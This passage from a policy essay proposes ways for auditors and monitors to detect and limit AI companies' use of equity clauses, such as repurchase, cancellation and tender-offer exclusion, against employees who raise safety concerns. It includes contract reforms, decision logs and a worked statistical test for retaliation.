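An auditor needs to settle publication terms before starting work. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, that confidentiality agreements cover pre-release test results. Outside evaluators therefore need OpenAI's approval to publish them. The industry has not agreed on a rule. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites an October 2026 Reuters report about a dispute over what independent reviews of AI companies should make public.

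An equity audit should be easier to publish than a test of a dangerous model. The completed grid reveals no trade secrets, and the company can black out names and prices without hiding who decides or by what standard.

### What current audits and ratings ask for

#### Frontier AI audits

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of leading developers. At higher levels, auditors get more access and can rely less on the company's word.

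| Level | Organizational access | Could it reach equity documents? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Written statements from the company, an organization chart and interviews with key staff | Probably not |
| 2 | Safety documents, governance decision records and interviews across several teams | Only if the auditor treats equity as part of governance |
| 3 | Authority to examine any system, process or decision | Yes |
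| 4 | Full access for several independent audit teams | Yes |

The paper's summary of access at each level does not name equity documents. At level 2, it lists release checklists and escalation logs as decision records, and interviews with safety, security, policy and product staff. The people who run equity plans usually work in legal, finance or human resources. Level 3 would give auditors access to almost anything, but in January 2026 the paper estimated that it might not be ready until early 2027. One of the first level 1 audits, by the paper's account, was the evaluator METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, a much narrower subject.

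The proposal still gives auditors a good reason to look at equity. It calls for them to learn what incentives people had when they wrote a company's documents, so they can judge how far to trust those documents. All four levels also rely on interviews with staff. A researcher may say less about a skipped test if the company could freeze $4.2 million of her equity, and an auditor who doesn't know about that power may take her caution as a sign that nothing is wrong. Auditors should therefore trace equity powers before they interview staff.

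Tracing equity documents would probably add little to the cost of an audit. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit costs $1 million or more. The tracing requires lawyers' time and a company willing to hand over its files, but no computing power or access to models.

#### The AI Safety Index

The July 2026 edition of the index rates nine companies' whistleblowing policies on 29 items, from anonymous reporting to protection for investigators. None concerns equity plans, repurchase rights or tender offers. The closest item is a list of prohibited forms of retaliation, such as demotion, harassment and termination. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all scored 10 out of 10 on that item, but a company could earn the same score while keeping complete discretion over who can sell shares in a tender offer.

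The Future of Life Institute's survey of companies comes closer. It asks whether any "employment-, separation-, or settlement-related agreements" contain non-disparagement or confidentiality clauses that could deter people from disclosing safety concerns. The question mentions equity only in one answer option, in which a company has such clauses but promises never to enforce them by withholding pay or equity. The question would have covered OpenAI's old exit papers but not section 7.9 of the Aestas agreement, because it is in an LLC agreement and restricts sales instead of speech.

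OpenAI answered that it has confidentiality clauses with exceptions for reports inside the company and to regulators, and no non-disparagement clauses except mutual ones. This answer covers limits on speech, but not whether the company can still exclude a critic from a share sale. In reply to another question, OpenAI said that its ban on retaliation covers reductions in pay or benefits. Leaving a former employee out of a tender might not count as reducing her pay, since she keeps the same number of shares.

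The survey in its present form could not collect unpublished equity documents, because it tells companies not to share confidential information and promises to publish their answers. It could still ask a factual question: "Can your company, its affiliates or its managers cancel, repurchase or exclude from a sale the vested equity of someone who has not committed fraud or a crime?" A "yes" would give an auditor a reason to ask for the clause. If a company falsely answered "no", it would be making a public misstatement, which a former employee with a copy of the clause could disprove.

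The index covers equity as part of a company's history. Its section on reporting culture mentions OpenAI's disputes over "equity-clawback clauses". But to reward reform, the guidance for that section gives evidence from the past 24 months twice the weight of older evidence. Reports from May 2024 had just passed that age when the institute finished collecting evidence in June 2026, so the dispute counts for less than it did.

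#### The AI Whistleblower Initiative

The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports insiders who want to raise concerns, has campaigned for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* described OpenAI as the only major AI company that had done so, and noted that none published data on how well its system worked. Anthropic has since published a policy for reporting breaches of its safety framework. The 2026 index still gave all nine companies 0 out of 10 for measuring the effectiveness of their whistleblowing systems.

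An auditor can compare a published policy with the equity documents, but shouldn't rely on the policy alone. The policy may bind the employer and its managers but not the separate entity or board committee that decides who may sell shares. An auditor should check whether the ban on retaliation applies to whoever makes that decision, and whether it protects people who have left. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, OpenAI's list of protected people includes contractors, suppliers and academic partners, but not former employees.

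## Ways to limit these powers and monitor their use

When an auditor questions a company's equity clauses, the company will often say it needs them, and sometimes it does. A limit that ignores a real business need is unlikely to last, because the board will look for a way around it. For each purpose the company gives, the auditor can ask whether a narrower clause would serve it without letting the company punish critics.

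### What companies need the discretion for

#### Fraud and theft of secrets

The best argument for a broad definition of Cause is that nobody can list in advance every way an employee might cheat a company. Waiting for a conviction can also take years, and by then a thief may have sold the shares and spent the money.

A company can deal with the delay before a ruling without judging the case itself. Its contract could name fraud, theft, bribery and the sale of trade secrets, and let the company freeze a person's equity as soon as it has evidence of one of them. The company could then cancel the equity only if a court or arbitrator found that the person had done it. It could not use equity to punish misconduct that the contract did not name, but it could still sue over the damage.

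A freeze would also keep a critic out of a tender offer, so the contract should make a false accusation expensive for the company. For example, an arbitrator could check the evidence within 30 days, and if the accusation later failed, the company would have to buy the person's equity at the price of any tender they had missed.

#### Confidential information

A company has some reason to worry about sellers who work for rivals, because sellers in a tender receive confidential papers under a nondisclosure agreement. That concern is about where a seller works now, not what they have said.

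A narrower clause could let the company exclude only people who work for a competitor on a list that it publishes before the tender. The company would have to offer those people a separate sale at the same price. OpenAI's old tender rules included a separate channel of this kind. The company would still risk a fraud claim if it bought their shares while hiding good news from them, so an outside adviser could read the confidential papers for the sellers and report only on whether the price was fair.

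The engineer from the earlier examples does not work for a competitor, so this clause would not cover her. If the company fears that she would pass the papers to a journalist, it could hold her to the same nondisclosure agreement as every other seller.

#### Limits on shareholder numbers

US law requires a private company above a certain size to report like a listed one if it has 2,000 holders of record, or 500 who are not accredited investors (roughly, wealthy or professional ones). But people who received their shares under an employee compensation plan generally don't count toward either limit, according to Cooley GO, a law firm's website for start-ups. The SEC set out the details in a 2016 rule. The law firm AHBL adds that the exception lasts only while the original recipient holds the shares.

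An employee who keeps her shares therefore generally does not count toward the limits, but an outsider who buys them can. If 300 employees sell to one fund, the sale normally adds one holder, or none if the company buys the shares itself. The limits are thus a good reason for a company to control who buys shares, but they hardly justify controlling which employees sell.

#### Scarce buyers

In Rippling's 2024 tender offer, shareholders sought to sell more than $2 billion of shares, but buyers would take only $590 million. If the offers had totaled exactly $2 billion, cutting every offer by the same percentage would have let each shareholder sell 29.5% of what they offered.

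If a critic had then offered another $4.2 million of shares, the percentage of their offered shares that everyone else could sell would have fallen to about 29.44%. A colleague who offered $100,000 of shares would have sold about $62 less. A shortage of buyers can justify an equal cutback or a published order of priority, but it is a weak reason to exclude one person.

The company may also have deliberately created the shortage. For example, OpenAI had already planned its August 2026 purchase of staff shares when it raised $122 billion in March, according to *IPO前再套现*, a Chinese financial news report by 李. It spent $7 billion on the shares, less than 6% of the money raised, so it could probably have bought more if holders had wanted to sell more.

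### Seven limits compared

The table shows which levers each limit would block. Several of the limits work only in combination.

| Limit | Cancellation | Low-price repurchase | Exclusion from a sale | Worse terms in a sale | How a company could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the power | Yes | Yes | Only if holders can then sell freely | Only if holders can then sell freely | Keep a similar power in another document |
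| Closed definition of Cause | If the power depends on Cause | If the price depends on Cause | Only if the tender terms use it | Only if the tender terms use it | Rely on a different ground |
| Price floor at the latest tender price | No | Yes | No | No | Buy just before a better-priced sale |
| Equal eligibility rules | No | No | Yes | Yes, if they also cover caps and timing | Pick a neutral-looking rule that excludes the critic |
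| Written reasons | No | No | No | No | Give a vague reason |
| Independent review | If the reviewer can reverse it | If the reviewer can reverse it | If the reviewer can act in time | If the reviewer can act in time | Choose a friendly reviewer or withhold facts |
| No-retaliation promise | If the holder can prove retaliation | If the holder can prove retaliation | If the holder can prove retaliation | If the holder can prove retaliation | Hide the motive |

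Deleting a power is the simplest way to limit it, and often the least burdensome for the company. OpenAI says that it has never canceled vested equity, so it would have lost very little by giving up the right to cancel a person's equity for refusing to sign a release. The power to exclude people from tender offers is harder to delete. As long as staff need permission to sell, somebody has to decide who may take part, and few private companies would let staff sell to anyone they like.

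#### A closed definition of Cause

A closed definition lists the grounds for Cause and states that there are no others. It should also state that criticizing the company's safety, legality or conduct is not Cause if the critic believes what they say, even when the criticism harms the business. Under this rule, a critic could lose millions of dollars for knowingly inventing a scandal, but not for getting a detail wrong.

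Confidentiality is the difficult part. When the engineer tells a journalist that a safety test was a sham, she reveals something about a confidential test. If any breach of confidentiality counts as Cause, the exception for criticism will protect almost nobody with inside knowledge. But if the exception covers any disclosure that someone calls a safety matter, a person could publish a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) and keep their equity.

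A workable compromise would protect disclosure of the facts a person needs to explain the danger, but not disclosure of model weights, security flaws or customers' data. An arbitrator, not the company, should decide whether a disclosure is protected. Some cases would still be hard to decide. For instance, a description of a dangerous capability could be the best evidence for a warning but also useful to a criminal.

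The narrower definition of Cause in a company's equity plan must also apply to its tender offers. Otherwise, the company could still keep critics from selling if its tender rules let it exclude people for violating company policies, as TechCrunch reported that SpaceX's did.

#### A price floor

A price floor would stop the company from repurchasing equity for less than the latest tender price. It would not force the company to overpay after a fall in value, because the company could choose not to buy. If the last tender price was $210 and the units are now worth $105, the company could leave them with the holder.

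The company could still buy at the floor just before the price rises. To prevent this, the contract could require a top-up payment if a tender or company sale within the next 12 months sets a higher price. If the company bought the engineer's 20,000 units at $210 and held a tender at $300 four months later, it would owe her another $1.8 million. The same rule would have helped Joseph Nemec, because the sale of Booz Allen's government business closed less than four months after the company redeemed his shares.

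#### Equal eligibility rules

Before a company goes public, equal eligibility rules for share sales are probably the most valuable limit on this list, because excluding someone from a sale is the easiest power for the company to use. OpenAI has already used rules that an outsider could apply and that don't depend on anyone's opinion of the seller. Fortune (2024) reported that participants in OpenAI's December 2024 tender had to have received their share units more than two years earlier, and Clark reported a two-year service requirement for the 2025 sale.

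A company can use a neutral rule to exclude a critic if it chooses the rule late. Suppose sellers must have held their units for a minimum period, and a critic received hers 20 months ago. A two-year minimum excludes her and an 18-month minimum doesn't, and the company could defend either. The plan should therefore fix the rule before anyone knows who it will exclude. It should also apply the rule to every sale that the company arranges, because the company could otherwise hold a public tender with strict rules and invite only favored holders to a private one.

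The company could also stop holding tenders altogether, but doing so to punish one critic would hurt every employee who wanted to sell.

#### Reasons and independent review

A written reason makes a decision easier to challenge, though it does not stop the company from using any of these powers. It should state the rule and the facts that satisfy it, not just refer to "business considerations". The contract should also bar the company from relying on a different reason later, unless the company could not have known the relevant facts at the time.

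Reviews work badly when the people being criticized conduct them. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, found this at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). GAO's *Actions Needed to Address Employee Misconduct Process and Ensure Accountability* (2018) examined 53 whistleblower disclosures that the VA had sent back to the offices or facilities where they began. The Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that handles whistleblower cases, had concerns about the VA's conclusions in 21 of them. Some investigators had reached a conclusion without interviewing the witness. GAO also found that 73 officials had both proposed and decided a dismissal, against policy, and one had done so seven times.

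A company can avoid part of this problem by requiring one person to propose an exclusion and another to approve it. The second person should come from outside the company, have the right to see the relevant files, and be chosen with input from staff who hold equity.

The reviewer can use questions from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's voluntary *Guidance for Establishing and Maintaining a Safety Conscious Work Environment* (2005), which suggests that senior managers check a proposed action against an employee before taking it. The managers ask whether the employee engaged in protected activity, such as raising a safety concern, whether the company knew about it, whether the action would harm the employee, and whether there is evidence linking the action to the protected activity. They also ask whether the company treated similar cases the same way and whether the manager proposing the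 action seems to be in an unnecessary hurry.

The NRC also suggests a holding period, in which the company delays the action while it looks further. A tender may close after 10 business days, so a holding period alone could outlast the sale. The company could instead set money aside so that a holder who won the review could sell at the tender price even after the sale had closed. With a limit of $2 million per seller, a reserve for 12 disputed exclusions would need at most $24 million, or 2.4% of a $1 billion tender.

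#### A promise that holders can enforce

A no-retaliation promise can cover all four powers, but only if equity holders can enforce it in court or arbitration. A statement in an employee handbook is usually too weak. The promise should be part of the equity contract, bind every affiliate and manager with power over the equity, and protect people who have left the company.

Proving motive is the main obstacle. The contract could borrow the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's rules of proof, which shift much of the burden to the company. Companies may object that weak performers could then protect themselves by criticizing someone, but a company with a published rule and a record of applying it to everyone should be able to meet that burden.

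The contract should also specify the remedy, because the loss from a missed sale is hard to measure. It could let the engineer sell $2 million of units at the missed tender's price within 90 days of winning her claim. If the price had halved by then, the company would pay $2 million for units worth $1 million. If the price had risen, she would keep her units, and the delay would be her only loss.

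Finally, the board must not be able to remove the promise on its own or decide that a change does not materially hurt holders. Requiring every affected holder's consent would be safest, but one person could then block a harmless correction. A large majority of staff holders could approve changes instead, as long as executives' units did not count, because founders with most of the votes could otherwise approve changes themselves.

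### A promise not to enforce a clause

In June 2024, OpenAI promised not to enforce forced redemption and said it "will revise our documents to reflect the same", as CNBC reported. The promise was a policy statement, but revising the documents would have changed what the company could legally do. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI revised them.

A policy statement promising not to use the power leaves the clause in the contract. New managers can reverse the policy, and a buyer of the company may decide that it isn't bound by a promise it didn't make. It may also be unclear which company made the promise. Section 7.8(g) gave the power to Aestas, but staff received the promise through OpenAI's equity software. An employee could argue in court that she had relied on the statement, but she would be much better protected if the contract no longer contained the power.

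In CNBC's account, OpenAI's commitment to revise its documents followed its promise about forced redemption. OpenAI also announced an equal sales limit for current and former staff, but the reported text does not include a commitment to write that limit into the contract. If OpenAI revised only the redemption clause, section 7.9 would still have let the manager choose who could sell and how much.

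Policy statements have some value. A company can issue one in a day, while an amendment may need legal work and the consent of many holders. Breaking a public promise also damages the company's reputation. But a statement may not reassure staff. After OpenAI promised not to cancel vested units, the former employee who emailed it about tenders still did not "feel safe from retaliation against us via our vested equity", according to CNBC.

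An auditor should ask for the signed amendment and check that it covers units the company has already granted, including those held by people who have left. For the Aestas agreement, one sentence might have been enough: "Section 7.8(g) is deleted for all units, and no one may restore it without the written consent of each affected holder."

### A log of every decision

Limits work better if someone checks how the company uses the powers that remain. The company should log every cancellation, repurchase, exclusion, cap and delay, as well as every refusal to let someone sell privately. An invented entry might look like this:

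| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Holder | Code 0217 |
| Event | Exclusion from the September tender |
| Equity affected | 9,500 units, worth about $2 million |
| Clause and rule | Section 7.9; staff of listed competitors use a separate sale |
| People responsible | The equity manager proposed it; the tender committee's chair approved it (with both names) |
| Reason and evidence | The holder confirmed that she joined a listed competitor in May |
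| Dates | Decision on August 20; notice to the holder on August 22 |
| Knowledge of any concern | Both people state that they knew of none |
| Outcome | She sold in the separate sale on October 3 |

An exclusion may leave no record of its own, because it only requires omitting a name. The auditor can find exclusions by comparing the ownership ledger with the list of invitations. If the ledger lists 400 people with vested equity and the company sent 388 invitations, the log should include the reasons the other 12 were left out.

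The company should keep a single log that identifies each holder by one code. GAO's *Whistleblowers* (2025) reports that, for the same five years, the Office of Special Counsel's data showed 90 settlements of VA whistleblowers' retaliation cases, while the VA's own whistleblower office had a record of only 30. Each office lacked information on outcomes outside its own process unless the other volunteered it. An AI company's records could have similar gaps if its equity team, personnel department and law firm keep them separately.

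GAO also found that the VA did not monitor whether it carried out its settlements. The log should therefore continue until the holder has received the money or regained the equity, in case the company does not act on a successful appeal.

#### The confidential list

An independent monitor then compares the log with a list of people who have raised concerns. The names could come from internal reports, public statements and staff who tell the monitor they have contacted a regulator. The monitor must finish the list before the company decides who may sell, because adding names afterwards would make it too easy to find a pattern or hide one.

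The company must never see the monitor's list of critics, because a leak could cause the retaliation the list is meant to detect. The monitor also needs to be careful about publishing results. If there are only five critics, reporting that the company excluded one of them may be enough to identify that person. The list will also miss people who reported anonymously, unless they choose to register with the monitor.

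GAO made this type of comparison by matching personnel records from 2010 to 2014 with 129 VA employees who had reported misconduct under their own names.

| | Whistleblowers | Rest of the VA |
|---|---|---|
| Disciplined in the year before reporting | 2% | 1% |
| Disciplined in the year of reporting | 10% | 1% |
| Disciplined in the year after | 8% | 1% |
| Absent from the next year's staff list | 66% | 9% |

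VA officials suggested that employees with a poor record may be more likely to report misconduct. The low rate of discipline in the year before they reported counts against this explanation, because employees with poor records should already have been disciplined. But some might have reported misconduct to protect themselves from discipline they knew was coming. GAO could not confirm the reason for any of the actions and called the pattern only an indication that retaliation could be occurring.

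### A worked example

Suppose 400 people hold vested equity when a tender offer opens, and the company excludes 12 of them. The monitor's list of critics includes 20 of the 400, and 4 of those 20 are among the 12. The company has excluded 20% of the critics and about 2% of everyone else.

To see how surprising this is, imagine that the company had drawn the 12 names from a hat. On average, 12 × 20/400 = 0.6 of them would be critics. The chance of drawing exactly *k* critics is

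C(20, *k*) × C(380, 12 − *k*) / C(400, 12),

where C(*n*, *r*) is the number of ways to choose *r* people from *n*.

| Critics among the 12 | Chance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 53.6% |
| 1 | 34.8% |
| 2 | 9.8% |
| 3 | 1.6% |
| 4 or more | 0.2% |

A random draw would exclude four or more critics about once in 570 tenders, so criticism, or something that tends to go with it, probably affected who was excluded. That is a strong reason to investigate, but it does not mean the company has only a 0.2% chance of being innocent.

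#### A legitimate reason

Critics may be more likely than other staff to have joined a competitor. Suppose that 24 of the 400 holders work for competitors, 8 of those 24 are critics, and all 12 excluded holders come from this group. If the company chose the 12 at random from the 24, it would exclude 4 critics on average, and 4 or more about two-thirds of the time, so the exclusion of 4 critics would no longer be surprising.

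The auditor should still ask why the company excluded only half of the group, and when it adopted the rule about competitors. If it adopted the rule a week after several critics joined the same rival, it may have done so to retaliate against them.

#### Disputed labels

The result also depends on who counts as a critic. One person may have written a memo about a dangerous model, while another complained once in a meeting about a rushed deadline. If the company persuades the monitor to take one of the four excluded critics off the list, chance alone would match or exceed the new result about 1.5% of the time. If the monitor takes two off, that rises to about 10%, and the result is no longer very surprising. The monitor should therefore write down the definition of a critic in advance and publish how much the result changes under a stricter or looser definition.

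#### Small numbers

Now suppose the list has only five critics, and one of them is among the 12. A random draw would include at least one of the five about 14% of the time, so the test cannot distinguish this result from chance. The company may still have excluded that person on purpose. A company could punish one well-known critic to frighten its staff without producing a statistically unusual result.

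Combining several tenders can help. If the same numbers occurred in four tenders, with one of five critics excluded each time, chance would produce four or more such exclusions about 0.2% of the time. This calculation assumes that the decisions are independent. If the company excludes the same critic four times because she still works for the same competitor, the four exclusions amount to a single piece of evidence.

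Checking many outcomes raises the risk of a false alarm. Suppose an auditor tests cancellations, repurchases, exclusions, caps and delays separately, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 23%. The auditor should choose the main test in advance and treat findings from the others as leads to investigate.

A person should review every exclusion of a critic, whatever the statistics show. An email that calls someone disloyal is better evidence than any statistic, and a reviewer may find it even when only one person has been excluded from a share sale.

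### When the log is empty

A log with no exclusions may mean that the company treats critics fairly, or that nobody dares to criticize it. Recruiters in the noncompete experiment turned down work because of a clause that the firm had agreed never to enforce, and a log of enforcement would have been empty.

Logging threats as well as actions would catch some of these cases. The company could record every letter or meeting in which a manager or lawyer mentions a person's equity in connection with a legal release, a complaint or a public statement. Such a log would have included OpenAI's exit letters for years.

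The NRC suggests other signs to watch, including the share of concerns that staff raise anonymously and whether they take concerns to the regulator instead of their managers. It also recommends surveys and exit interviews, and warns that no single indicator is enough. A rise in anonymous reports could mean that staff are more afraid, or that the company has just advertised a new hotline.

Exit interviews are unreliable if the person leaving still needs the company's permission to sell their equity. An outside interviewer could speak to former staff a year after they leave and keep their names from the company. People who have already sold all their equity would be especially useful to interview, because they no longer risk a future sale by describing what they kept quiet about.
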